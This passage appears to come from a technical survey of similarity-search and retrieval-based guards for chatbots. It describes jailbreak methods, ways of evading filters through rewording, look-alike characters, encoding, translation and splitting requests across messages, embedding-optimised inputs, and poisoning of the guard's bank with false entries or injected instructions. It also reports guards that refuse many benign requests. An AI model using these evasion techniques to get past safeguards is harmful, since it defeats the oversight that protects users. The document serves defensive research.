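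Chen and colleagues also tested how far the judge follows its examples by reversing every label in the bank and deleting the explanations. The judge labelled 99.5 per cent of the safe prompts unsafe, but only 12.3 per cent of the unsafe prompts safe. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. If that is right, a provider can tighten the policy by adding entries but will find it much harder to relax it that way.

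The Xiaohongshu experiment supports the same conclusion. Lu and colleagues simulated a policy change by exempting content such as legal education, which changed the labels of a fifth of the posts. CaseLaw's average recall fell only from 83.9 to 82.8 per cent, because its decision depends directly on the current labels. Class-RAG's average recall fell from 78.6 to 66.1 per cent.

### Membrane: a violation and its benign counterpart in one entry

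An entry can resemble a prompt in topic but have little in common with how the prompt tries to get past the guard. Membrane, from researchers at KAIST and the Korean bank KakaoBank, therefore stores descriptions of attack strategies, called cells, instead of past prompts (Choi, Yang and colleagues, *MEMBRANE*, 2026). Each cell names a strategy, such as persuasion or role-play, along with the action requested and the harm intended. It also lists the conditions for blocking a prompt and for allowing a similar but benign one.

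For example, a cell about persuasive requests for weapons would block requests for operational detail framed as fiction or research, but allow discussion of defensive safety measures. Cells for agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks) also describe the tool action and when it is safe.

Membrane writes its cells from pairs of prompts, one harmful and the other a benign counterpart. After the judge assesses both, a language model decides whether to create, update or delete a cell, or leave the bank unchanged. Another call to the model writes the cell's text, and ordinary code rejects cells that are malformed or nearly identical to existing ones. The bank holds at most 200 cells.

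A new prompt then goes through three steps:

1. The system embeds the prompt and retrieves the 15 most similar cells. There is no minimum similarity, because the aim is to avoid missing a relevant cell.
2. A language model marks each cell as applicable, possibly applicable or not applicable, and the system normally discards those in the last group.
3. The judge receives the prompt with the remaining cells and decides whether to block it.

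In the phishing bank, one cell could combine entry A with the leaflet. Its rule would be to block messages that impersonate a bank to collect passwords, but allow warnings about such messages. The difference between 0.97 and 0.96 would no longer matter, since either score is high enough to retrieve the cell.

### How Membrane compares with RAD and other guards

Choi and colleagues compared Membrane with RAD (Retrieval-Augmented Defense), which they classify as a memory-based guard that retrieves and reranks stored material. The first test used 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and 320 benign counterparts. They disguised the harmful requests with six automated jailbreak methods. A second test used 176 harmful and 176 benign agent tasks from AgentHarm. In that test, the other memory-based guards were GuardAgent and AGrail. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests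 that got through, with refusals of benign requests in the last row.

| Jailbreak method | RAD, HarmBench | Membrane, HarmBench | GuardAgent, AgentHarm | AGrail, AgentHarm | Membrane, AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (repeated refinement) | 36.9 | 16.0 | 10.8 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 45.9 | 22.3 | 35.8 | 55.7 | 53.2 |
| TAP (branching search) | 30.0 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 39.8 | 26.3 |
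| ReNeLLM (harmless-looking tasks) | 11.3 | 0.3 | 31.3 | 34.1 | 11.9 |
| FlipAttack (reversed text) | 31.3 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 26.7 | 0.9 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (learned strategies) | 60.6 | 20.5 | 24.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| Benign requests refused | 2.8–4.4 | 2.9–6.1 | 52–53 | 28–32 | 7–14 |

Membrane let fewer harmful requests through than RAD under every method, and the two refused benign prompts at similar rates. RAD's low refusal rate seems to conflict with Choi and colleagues' argument that a memory without benign counterparts makes a guard refuse too much. However, their benign HarmBench prompts were easy, with human raters giving them an average of 1.23 on a five-point scale of how harmful they looked. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of benign prompts that deliberately resemble harmful ones, Membrane still refused 33.5 per cent, compared with 56.9 per cent for its judge without the memory.

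In the agent tests, GuardAgent stopped more harmful tasks than Membrane under four of the six attack methods, but it refused more than half of the benign tasks. Membrane refused far fewer benign tasks but admitted 53.2 per cent of the harmful tasks disguised by persuasion, 44.3 per cent of those refined by PAIR and 42.8 per cent of those from AutoDAN-Turbo. These three methods produce fluent text that reads like a legitimate request, so little in its wording or structure helps the judge recognise the harm.

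The guard gets better at blocking an attack as it sees more examples. In another test, the researchers built the memory from five attack methods, then gave the guard a stream of prompts using a sixth. When the sixth method was persuasion, the guard let through 73.9 per cent of harmful agent tasks with its memory frozen. With a memory that was updated during the test, this fell to 34.5 per cent by the end of the stream, although refusals of benign tasks rose from 5.1 to 17.0 per cent.

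### What each part of Membrane contributes

Choi and colleagues also tested Membrane while adding its parts one at a time. The table gives average percentages for HarmBench across the six jailbreak methods and the undisguised requests. They ran this experiment on a later build, so the last row differs slightly from their main results.

| What the judge receives | Harmful requests admitted | Benign requests refused |
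|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 52.8 | 4.3 |
| Similar past prompts and the verdicts on them | 42.4 | 1.9 |
| Structured cells instead of past prompts | 15.5 | 13.7 |
| Cells with conditions for blocking and allowing | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Cells written from harmful and benign pairs | 13.2 | 3.7 |
| The same cells after the relevance check | 11.2 | 3.9 |

Retrieving raw past prompts helped a little, but most of the protection came from rewriting them as descriptions of a strategy, with the same judge and number of retrieved items. These structured cells also made the judge refuse many more benign prompts until the researchers wrote the cells from pairs.

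Removing one part at a time from the finished agent version gave similar results. Without the paired learning, the share of benign tasks refused rose from 6.3 to 26.2 per cent. It rose to 20.5 per cent without the conditions for blocking and allowing, and to 17.1 per cent without the description of the tool action. Removing the relevance check had a smaller effect, raising the share of harmful tasks admitted from 25.9 to 28.9 per cent.

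The relevance check is also the slowest part. On the researchers' hardware, Membrane averaged 12.9 seconds per HarmBench prompt with the check and 2.3 seconds without it. RAD took 6.3 seconds and made 11 calls to a language model, while Membrane made two. Dropping the check raised the share of harmful HarmBench requests admitted from 9.1 to 12.7 per cent, an increase that a chat service might well accept for faster responses.

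### When the search finds nothing relevant

In Class-RAG and Membrane, a high similarity score never blocks a prompt by itself. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that in Class-RAG and similar designs, the database entries mainly supply context or trigger a response, while a later model or a separate rule interprets the policy. The search still determines which precedents that model gets. *CARO* (2026) points out that a judge that reasons by analogy with retrieved cases is therefore limited to the analogies in the database.

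When a prompt has no relevant entry in the database, the outcome depends on the design. A filter that blocks on the best score and a two-stage system like TikTok's both let the prompt through. CaseLaw sends it to a person. Class-RAG still supplies four examples, which worked worse than supplying none on the outside collections. Membrane passes the two most similar cells to the judge even if its relevance check rejects every cell.

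The Class-RAG results suggest that leaving out weak examples might be safer, but Class-RAG's judge had been trained to rely on examples. Membrane's judge treats cells as background information, so irrelevant ones may mislead it less. A provider can settle the question for its own judge by testing it with no examples, irrelevant examples and relevant ones.

Without a relevant entry, the judge relies on the written policy and its own training. Working this way, the small model in Membrane admitted 52.8 per cent of harmful HarmBench requests instead of 11.2 per cent. A stronger judge would probably depend less on the bank. A new entry is most likely to help with prompts unusually distant from existing entries, like those that Sangfor's system picks out for its staff.

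## Rewording, encoding and violations not seen before

A prompt that asks for something the bank covers can still be far from every entry if the user has reworded it, altered its characters, translated it or split it across several messages. An undisguised prompt can also be far from every entry if the bank has no examples of that kind of harm yet. Each of these affects the vector differently, so a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

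### Paraphrase

Contrastive training teaches an embedding model to place texts with the same meaning close together, so similarity search should handle paraphrases better than other kinds of evasion. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) lists handling paraphrases among the method's advantages, along with working in any language and missing few variations of known jailbreaks. A paraphrase still moves the vector, because no two phrases have quite the same associations and the small shifts add up. Changing the genre or setting usually moves it further, because the embedding model treats those as part of the subject.

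Researchers have published few measurements of plain similarity search under paraphrase. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) reports a similar measurement for a Microsoft system that lets separate services compare attacks without sharing their users' prompts. The system keeps only the sign of each number in an embedding, as a 1 or a 0, and flips about 12 per cent of these bits at random for privacy. In the test, GPT-4o rewrote known attacks, and replacing up to ten words with synonyms made almost no difference to the results. When GPT-4o paraphrased the whole prompt, the system matched 95 per cent of the attacks to their originals, and 92 per cent of its matches were correct. The corresponding figures for SimHash, an older kind of text fingerprint, were 80 and 75 per cent.

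A second test used ordinary embeddings to find an attack's counterpart in a log of real chatbot prompts. The top result was correct 86.5 per cent of the time when the log held 10,000 prompts, and 85.3 per cent when it held 100,000.

A provider should probably expect worse results. GPT-4o's paraphrases weren't written to get past a filter, and the benign examples in the first test were pairs of unrelated prompts, which any loose threshold can tell apart. If the traffic includes benign prompts that resemble violations, the threshold has to be stricter, and it catches fewer paraphrases.

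In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested rewording designed to evade the filter. The first stage of their guard scores each prompt by its three nearest neighbours among about 2,400 stored jailbreaks. A language model had up to 20 rounds to reword each of 1,440 jailbreaks with synonyms, and 232 of them (16.1 per cent) ended up below the threshold. Rewording may explain only part of that figure. Of the unaltered jailbreaks, 6.9 per cent passed both this stage and the next, so at least that share was already below the threshold.

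The next stage, in which an LLM compares the prompt with summaries of published attack methods, stopped all but 48 of the 232, and 20 of those made the target model misbehave. The unaltered jailbreaks succeeded 4.9 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent for the reworded ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that rewording may remove some of what makes a jailbreak work.

Synonyms are a mild form of rewording, however. Many of the jailbreaks consisted mainly of a long fixed template, and two of those templates came from the same public collection that the bank drew on. The guard as a whole caught every jailbreak built on the simplest templates, and 70 to 77 per cent of those from PAIR, which has another language model repeatedly rewrite the entire prompt. Someone who can see the scores can also attack the embedding model itself by searching for wording that lowers them.

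### Altered characters

Language models and embedding models process text as tokens rather than individual letters. A common word is often a single token, for which the model has learned a useful vector. Changing one character may cause the tokenizer to split the word into fragments that have little to do with its meaning. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that this tends to be a bigger problem for tokenizers that keep whole words together than for those that use smaller pieces.

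Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the damage in nine embedding models. They corrupted sentences and checked how well the similarity scores still agreed with people's ratings. If ε is the share of words or characters corrupted, the share of the original agreement that remains is close to

e^(−kε)

*k* was between 1.41 and 1.57 for all nine models when they deleted words, and between 5.68 and 8.70 when they replaced characters at random. Deleting 10 per cent of the words therefore leaves about 86 per cent of the agreement, while replacing 10 per cent of the characters leaves only 42 to 57 per cent.

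The comparison makes altered characters look more harmful than they are, because altering one character in ten damages about 41 per cent of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵). Deleting 41 per cent of the words would leave about 54 per cent of the agreement, so damaging a word harms the vector roughly as much as deleting it. But a person or a capable chatbot can often still read the damaged word, so the chatbot receives the full request while the filter in effect checks a text with words missing.

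### Class-RAG and eight text alterations

Chen and colleagues tested Class-RAG, Meta's filter for image prompts, on prompts altered in eight ways. The first two columns of scores in the table give PR-AUC on the collection used in training, with and without retrieved examples. The last column gives PR-AUC on the outside collection I2P++, with the enlarged bank.

| Alteration | Judge without retrieval | Class-RAG | Class-RAG on I2P++ |
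|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.791 |
| Changed case | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.843 |
| Inserted punctuation | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.318 |
| Inserted spaces | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.601 |
| Merged words | 0.905 | 0.927 | 0.815 |
| Inserted text | 0.877 | 0.920 | 0.816 |
| Split words | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.613 |
| Typing errors | 0.811 | 0.877 | 0.742 |
| Look-alike characters | 0.697 | 0.805 | 0.549 |

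On the training collection, changing the case did no harm, and look-alike characters did the most harm. Ordinary text contains many words in capitals, so a language model can learn that they mean the same as the lower-case versions. A look-alike character appears almost identical on the screen, but a computer treats it as a different character that seldom occurs inside an English word, so the tokenizer breaks the word up.

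These scores come from a fine-tuned LLM judge that was given four examples, so they are weak evidence of how well similarity works alone. The judge alone also scored 1.000 on prompts with changed letter case, so the search may have contributed nothing there. The I2P++ column is somewhat better evidence about the search, because most of the score there came from the added entries. Inserted punctuation removed most of that gain, although it did not lower scores on the training collection. The search may have retrieved less useful entries for the altered prompts, but the judge could also be the cause.

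The usual remedy is to normalise the text before embedding it, by replacing look-alike characters with standard letters, deleting invisible ones and repairing the spacing. The provider has to normalise the bank entries in the same way so that they remain comparable with the prompts. Normalisation can also damage legitimate text. Replacing look-alike letters can corrupt Greek and Russian sentences, changing punctuation can alter the meaning of computer code, and a spelling corrector may turn an unfamiliar name or slang term into a harmless word. To limit this damage, a filter can embed both the original and the cleaned version and act on the higher score, but this doubles the work and gives each benign prompt a second chance to match by accident.

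Another remedy is to train the embedding model on damaged text. Tao and colleagues improved accuracy under noise by up to 19 per cent this way, with no loss on clean text. The gain applies to the scale of damage used in training, so a model trained on text with missing words may still do badly on text with altered characters.

### Encoded text

Encoding changes the whole text and leaves few familiar tokens. The embedding model still returns a vector, but the vector mostly reflects what the string looks like. Storing an encoded violation in the bank is therefore a poor solution, because the stored example may match harmless text in the same encoding and miss the same violation in a different one.

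Chang and colleagues included two sets of encoded jailbreaks in their tests. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of them, while GuardrailAgent caught 98.1 per cent of one set and 99.4 per cent of the other. Similarity search probably contributed little, because the LLM stage alone was enough for most kinds of attack. That stage can detect that a prompt has hidden content without identifying the content. The study's 1,000 benign prompts were ordinary instructions and role-play, so the low false positive rate of 1.6 per cent doesn't measure how often the guard would stop a programmer who pastes in encoded data.

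A filter can recognise common encodings by their format, decode them and embed the result. Decoding restores the original wording exactly, so it is more reliable than spelling correction, but it works only for encodings the filter's developers anticipated. A chatbot may be able to read an encoding that the filter has no rule for. The provider can send any text the filter can't decode to a second stage, but this also means extra checks on code, data files and chemical formulas.

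### Translation

A multilingual embedding model places a sentence and its translation close together, because its developers trained it on text in many languages and often on translated pairs. An English bank can then match a prompt in Arabic. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* tests how well this works by comparing its English bank with two programs' translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table shows the percentage of violations that the embedding model bge-m3 caught with false positives held to about 1 per cent.

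| Test collection | English | Six translations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection attacks with common templates | 91.9 | 78.5–87.7 |
| Held-out prompts from the bank's own source | 25.6 | 20.1–22.8 |
| JailbreakBench (varied harmful requests) | 23.0 | 14.0–21.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 (broad range of unsafe content) | 3.3 | 4.5–6.4 |

Translation lowered the detection rate by at most about 13 points, far less than the difference between collections. The claim that the method works in any language holds up reasonably well for these three languages with this embedding model, but less well with other models. Multilingual-e5-large caught 24.4 per cent of prompts from the bank's own source in English and only 4.8 per cent in one of the Chinese versions.

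Translation also shifts the scores. On that same collection, keeping false positives near 1 per cent required a threshold of 0.79 for English but only 0.73 to 0.75 for the translations. A provider that applied the English threshold everywhere would miss violations in other languages that a lower threshold would catch. Separate thresholds solve this if the provider has enough labelled benign traffic in each language, which is least likely for the languages that embedding models handle worst. Translating every prompt into English first avoids separate thresholds but adds delay and translation errors.

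A bank of English examples also lacks scams, slurs and slang that exist only in other languages, so even a perfect multilingual model would have no entry to match them to.

### Added keywords on a Japanese export-control chatbot

Users can also move a vector by adding words. Unrelated text dilutes a violation, as the office example showed, and well-chosen text can pull a prompt towards something the filter permits. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi studied the second case in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, using a chatbot meant to answer only questions about Japanese export controls.

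The researchers compared two filters. One averaged the embeddings of 86 permitted questions and refused any question too far from that average. The other was a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between two groups, here the 86 permitted questions and 86 others. They then added one to five export-control terms to 336 off-topic questions. The table shows the percentage refused.

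| Embedding model | Centre, 1 term | Centre, 5 terms | Classifier, 1 term | Classifier, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 51.5 |
| bge-m3 | 71.4 | 28.6 | 97.0 | 70.2 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55.1 | 8.9 | 98.2 | 68.5 |
| Japanese BERT | 71.4 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 64.3 |
| Japanese–English Sentence-BERT | 78.0 | 19.6 | 89.3 | 56.5 |

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centre is much more robust than the classifier. They argue that random export-control terms blur a question's focus and push it away from the tight group of permitted questions. That fits the first row. In the other four, however, the classifier refused more off-topic questions at both levels, and the added terms usually moved questions towards the centre. The result depends mostly on the embedding model. The study also counts only refusals of off-topic questions, so a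 filter that refused everything would score 100 per cent.

In a smaller test, the researchers gave the filters 34 off-topic questions in English. Filters using Japanese BERT, a model trained only on Japanese, refused all of them with either method, presumably because the model couldn't process English and so placed the questions far from every permitted one. A filter built on permitted examples therefore tends to refuse text its model can't process, while one built on violations tends to let it through because text that resembles nothing in the bank gets a low score.

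### Requests spread over several messages

A user can also split a forbidden request across messages that each look harmless. The embedding model may encode each message accurately, but no single vector represents the whole request.

Suppose two consecutive messages to the phishing provider have the vectors (7, 1) and (−5, 5). Each has a best score of 0.71 against the bank, so both pass. Their average is (1, 3), which scores 0.95. The filter would have blocked the request if it had embedded the two messages together and the result had been close to that average.

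A provider can check the last few messages together as well as one by one. Longer stretches bring back dilution, and checking several lengths produces more accidental matches. A language model could first summarise what the user seems to be asking for, much as Xiaohongshu's system condenses a post before embedding it. That would require another model call for each new message, and the filter would work only if the summary included the harmful part.

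The filter can also track each user over time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a detector that keeps a running average of recent scores from each source. In a test, the detector blocked a prompt it would otherwise have passed, because it followed ten prompts that had scored below the threshold. The test confirms that the mechanism works as intended, but doesn't measure how often it raises false alarms. A fraud investigator who sends near-threshold prompts all day might be wrongly blocked, and an attacker can escape the running average by opening a second account.

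### Harms with no entry nearby

Munirathinam identifies the basic weakness of matching against known attacks as missing harms unlike anything stored, and the Aegis results above show how large that weakness can be. The bank in that study held prompt-injection attacks and jailbreaks, while Aegis covers many kinds of unsafe content, so the search missed nearly all the violations even in undisguised English. Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem, because catching about half of the violations meant also flagging 29 per cent of the benign prompts.

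Checking the chatbot's answer gives the provider another chance to catch a violation, because the answer may be in plain language and in one place even if the request was encoded or split into pieces. Chang and colleagues compare answers with about 900 stored examples of unsafe ones. They tested this on jailbreaks that had drawn unsafe content from the target model. The input check missed 13.7 per cent of these, and the output check caught only 15.9 per cent of those misses, raising total detection from 86.3 to 88.5 per cent. A bank of past answers has the same gap as a bank of past prompts, since the answer to a new kind of request may not resemble any stored example. An LLM judge that checks the answer against the written policy doesn't need a matching example.

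When the output check catches a violation, GuardrailAgent adds the prompt to its input bank. Starting with no stored material, it raised input detection from 3.3 to 80.0 per cent after an average of about 90 attack prompts. It began to detect fixed templates after a few examples but improved much less on PAIR and TAP, whose prompts vary more. GuardrailAgent doesn't add prompts whose violations the output check misses, so people still need to review samples and user reports.

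Automatic collection also brings in mislabeled entries. GuardrailAgent's initial bank came from public jailbreak collections. One entry labeled as a jailbreak was a trip-planning prompt, and it matched a harmless request for a one-day tour of Rome.

### Multiplying one example into many

Once someone has found a new violation, the provider can have a language model write variations on it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this approach on models of the time, including GPT-4o. They used six attack strategies:

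- repeated refinement by another model
- hiding the request inside a harmless-looking task
- persuading the model to change its rules
- filling the prompt with examples of compliance
- gradual escalation over several messages
- ciphers

For each attack strategy, the defender saw a few successful examples, and Llama-3.1-70B produced up to 1,000 imitations of them aimed at other harms. Five defences used these examples. One generated text patterns to block, another fine-tuned a guard model, and a third trained a classifier on embeddings. The fourth gave a guard model the five most similar examples, and the last added a protective instruction to the user's prompt. The researchers tested each defence on new attacks of the same form and on altered variants, such as a cipher the defender had not seen.

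With one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the success rate of attacks by 99.6 per cent for the familiar form and 93.6 per cent for the altered variants. The embedding defence lost considerably more of its effect on altered variants. It was a logistic regression, which gives each number in the vector a fixed weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Because it did not search for nearest neighbours, its result does not measure how well a violation bank would perform. The guard that used similar examples is closer to the designs in the previous section, and it lost less of its effect on altered variants than the logistic regression did.

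Imitations helped the fine-tuned guard most. With the full set, its average attack success rate across both kinds of test fell from 12 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, while the embedding defence's rate fell by roughly half. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence adapts may design new strategies to evade it.

Adding imitations to a violation bank can raise the false positive rate, as adding any new entries can. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, with one set of Russian translations, using the whole bank instead of a quarter of it raised the share of violations caught from 65 to 82 per cent, but also raised the false positive rate from 23 to 44 per cent. Close imitations are little better than duplicates, and looser ones are more likely to match innocent prompts.

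A provider can test a new entry before deciding how many variants to store. *PatchBench* (2026), which measures the side effects of repairs to a model's internal activations, has a suitable design for this test. For each failure, a language model writes 19 harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, three changes to punctuation, one to capitalization and three to spelling or grammar. It also writes ten benign prompts, five with the same structure as the original and five that reuse its alarming words. Ideally, a new entry would match all 19 harmful variants and none of the benign prompts. If it misses only the translations, the provider needs a better multilingual model or a separate threshold, and more English paraphrases won't help.

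## Attacks on the embedding model and the bank

Rewording a prompt to evade the filter takes no inside knowledge. An attacker who knows which embedding model the provider uses, or who can influence what goes into the bank, can do more damage, including to other users.

| What the attacker knows or controls | What that makes possible | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding model | Inputs that score too low (a miss) or too high (a false match) | Re-centred vectors, a second stage that reads the text |
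| Scores or decisions | Learning what the filter lets through, which leads to misses | Hidden scores, rate limits |
| A copy of the stored vectors | Reconstructing entries and learning what the bank lacks | Access controls |
| The reporting channel | False entries that block legitimate users or exempt violations | Review, provenance records |
| Write access to the bank | The same false entries without any review | Access controls, low weight for unvetted entries |

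These attackers may want the filter to miss their own content, as scammers do, or to block other people's content in order to suppress criticism or damage a service. Knowledge of the embedding model is the easiest of the five to get, because many providers use a model that anyone can download or rent.

### Optimised inputs and re-centred vectors

An attacker can optimise an input to shift its embedding, and the effect can carry over to other embedding models. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, tested this on three kinds of classifier trained on one model's embeddings, and found that such inputs reduced detection almost to guessing. They also found a cheap defence. The provider averages the embeddings of a large sample of ordinary text, subtracts this mean μ from every vector, and scales the result back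 to length 1:

ẽ = (e − μ) / ‖e − μ‖

This restored much or all of the lost performance, and it improved detection on unaltered text too.

The defence works because the embeddings of ordinary texts lie in a narrow band around their mean direction. They vary widely perpendicular to that direction but very little along it, so the component along it carries almost no information about meaning. Many optimised inputs shift this component to values that ordinary text rarely produces.

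Suppose every ordinary vector has a component of 0.8 along the mean direction and one of 0.6 perpendicular to it. For a benign prompt and an unrelated entry, the 0.6 components are also perpendicular to each other, so the similarity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If an attacker pushes the prompt's vector to 0.9 along the mean direction and 0.44 perpendicular to it, the similarity rises to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, although the prompt is no more related to the entry. Subtracting the mean leaves the entry with no component along the mean direction, so the similarity is 0 both before and after the push.

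Re-centring can't restore meaning that the attack has removed from the embedding. If the component perpendicular to the mean shrinks to nothing, the corrected vector matches no entry in the bank and the filter lets the prompt through. Liang and colleagues used inputs optimised for the uncorrected vectors, so an attacker who knows about the correction might do better.

Standardisation, a seemingly similar remedy that divides each dimension by its usual spread, gave little protection. Liang and colleagues suggest that it magnifies the attacker's shift because ordinary texts have so little spread along the mean direction.

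How much a provider gains from re-centring depends on the embedding model. A follow-up paper, *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025), compared five models closely and found mean vectors with lengths from 0.19 to 0.85. When embeddings have length 1, the average similarity of two random texts is the square of the mean vector's length, so it ranged from about 0.04 to 0.72 across these models. Removing the mean direction clearly improved classification in 29 of 38 models and clearly harmed it in none, but most of the 38 had long mean vectors, where the correction has the most to remove. Full whitening, which gives every direction the same spread, lowered the average score of all five models in the close comparison, so some of the unevenness in spread evidently carries useful information.

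A provider that adopts the correction has to apply it to both the entries and the prompts, then choose a new threshold. In the example above, the correction lowered the score for unrelated texts from 0.64 to 0.

### Planted hubs

An attacker who can insert vectors directly can exploit the same geometry by creating hubs, which are entries that are near neighbours of many prompts. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added central vectors equal to about 1 per cent of a search database. With exact search, up to 94.4 per cent of queries then had at least one planted vector among their ten nearest neighbours.

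Such an entry in a violation bank could block many legitimate users, but only if its scores exceed the threshold, and Li and colleagues measured ranks instead of scores. A vector pointing exactly in the mean direction has an average similarity to ordinary text equal to the mean's length. That length is 0.85 for the most crowded of the five models in the follow-up study, so the phishing provider would send much of its traffic to review but would not block most of it. For the least crowded model it is 0.19, which is too low to have any effect. A hub at the centre of a single topic would score higher with prompts on that topic.

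Re-centring, one of two kinds of defence that Li and colleagues tried, cut the planted vectors' share of the top ten results to between 1.7 and 12.3 per cent, but it also lowered recall to between 59 and 77 per cent. Any change in the original neighbours seems to count as an error in that recall figure, so it may overstate the harm to a filter.

The other defence searches the database with a sample of its own vectors and removes any vector that turns up unusually often. On one collection, this reduced the planted share from 77 to 7 per cent when the attacker had worked from the database's contents, but only from 93 to 92 per cent when the attacker had worked from public collections of queries. In the second case, the planted vectors were close to users' queries but far from the stored documents used as probes. A provider would probably do better to probe its bank with real traffic.

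The attacker also chose each of these planted vectors first and attached text to it afterwards, so the vectors were not computed from their text. A provider that computes every vector itself from the submitted text is therefore safe from this form of the attack. One that has imported vectors can recompute them from their text with the same model and look for mismatches.

### False entries in Membrane

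Attackers can also poison a bank by adding ordinary text with the wrong label. Choi and colleagues tested this on Membrane, the guard whose judge reads retrieved descriptions of attack strategies. In one version, the attacker controlled only the feedback from which Membrane writes its entries, and in the other, the attacker wrote entries directly into the store.

The table shows the results when the attacker added false entries at a rate of 20 per cent. The two columns come from separate runs. The false entries described harmless requests as attacks in the runs measuring benign refusals, and attacks as harmless in the runs measuring attack success.

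| Route for the false entries | Benign requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean store) | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Through the feedback | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Straight into the store | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Straight into the store, with low weight | 10.8% | 2.1% |

Attack success never exceeded 2.5 per cent, while writing entries directly into the bank tripled the refusals. Choi and colleagues explain that the judge receives the entries as background and doesn't have to follow them. To let an attack through, a false entry has to make the judge treat a harmful request as harmless, despite its safety training. To cause a refusal, it probably only has to make the judge more cautious about a request that already sounds sensitive. Reversing the labels in Class-RAG had a similarly lopsided effect.

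The refusals were concentrated on the topics of the false entries, so users asking about those topics would have fared worse than the average of 32.1 per cent. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knows the judge's instructions and writes entries to exploit them.

The low weight keeps unvetted entries out of the search results. Membrane converts each cosine similarity to a score between 0 and 1, using (1 + cos)/2, and multiplies it by the entry's weight, so an unvetted entry with a weight of 0.1 can score at most 0.1. A vetted entry with full weight scores higher whenever its cosine similarity is above −0.8, which is nearly always the case. In the test, Membrane stopped retrieving the false entries altogether.

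In practice, then, the low weight would quarantine new entries, including genuine ones, until someone had vetted them. This gives up some of the speed that makes a bank attractive. A provider might exempt entries from its own moderators.

### When the best match decides alone

A filter that blocks on the best match has no judge to disregard a false entry. If an attacker gets a real bank's fraud warning stored as a violation, that single entry will make the filter block every prompt that resembles the warning closely enough.

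If the bank holds only violations, a false entry can only raise scores, so it can't directly cause a miss. But it can indirectly let real violations pass if staff respond to complaints about wrongly flagged content by raising the threshold for the whole bank. If the bank also holds benign examples and the system applies the label of the nearest entry, a violation stored as benign immediately exempts its close copies.

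### Poisoned retrieval in intrusion detection

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which false entries do cause misses. The system classifies network traffic records as benign or as one of nine kinds of attack. For each new record, it retrieves five of 2,000 labelled examples and passes them to a language model, which chooses the label. The researchers added copies of attack records relabelled as benign, keeping the original vectors so that real attacks would retrieve them.

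When false entries amounted to 30 per cent of the store, the F1 score averaged over all ten classes fell from 0.270 to 0.167. The model presumably had less knowledge of its own to weigh against the examples here, since a line of traffic statistics doesn't look dangerous the way a request for a weapon does. But even before the attack, the system scored far below a conventional classifier, which reached 0.678 on the same records.

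One or two false entries changed nothing, and Apurba and colleagues conclude that the other neighbours dilute them. But the test could hardly have detected an effect, because few of its 499 records would have had a particular false entry among their five neighbours. The average would barely change even if the system got all of those records wrong. An attacker who wants to exempt one kind of traffic, or block one kind of prompt, doesn't need to change the average.

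The paper's main defence compares each entry with the average vector of every class and lowers the entry's rank if the nearest average belongs to a class other than its label. The paper reports that at a 30 per cent poison rate, the defended system kept 57 per cent of its clean performance, while the undefended system kept 62 per cent. At every poison rate from 5 per cent up, the defended system scored the same as or slightly below the undefended one, apparently because the reranking also displaced useful examples. Discarding entries with low similarity to the query did even worse.

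The same check may be more useful for choosing entries for human review, where a false alarm only wastes a reviewer's time. In a content filter it would raise many false alarms, because a benign look-alike such as the phishing leaflet naturally lies near the violations.

Another experiment supports the concern about relying on one match. The researchers hid instructions to the language model inside a retrieved example. The instructions changed the label in 0.6 to 2.4 per cent of cases when the model also saw four clean examples, and in 35 to 55 per cent when it saw only the altered one. A judge that reads a single retrieved entry is exposed to this attack, while a filter that only compares vectors is not, because it can't follow instructions.

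### Vetting new entries

A false entry in a content filter is most likely to cause over-blocking, which a provider can test for before the entry takes effect. The provider runs the new entry against recent traffic without blocking anything, and a person reads a sample of the matching prompts. This catches honest mistakes as well as planted entries. Counting the matches isn't enough, because an entry aimed at one newspaper or campaign may match only a few prompts, all of them legitimate.

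If each entry has a provenance record listing its source, date and reviewers, staff who discover a malicious account can find and suspend everything it contributed. The provider can also use these records to give entries from trusted moderators full weight immediately while holding those from public reports for review.

Even careful vetting lets some bad entries through, like the cartoon in the Oversight Board's Colombian case. Meta has since begun testing a "hygiene sweep", which uses appeals to find the causes of false positives. The Board also asked Meta to limit the time between flagging an entry for a new review and removing it. Attackers can file appeals too, to try to get genuine violations removed from the bank, so appeals should lead to a review rather than automatic deletion.

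### What the bank reveals

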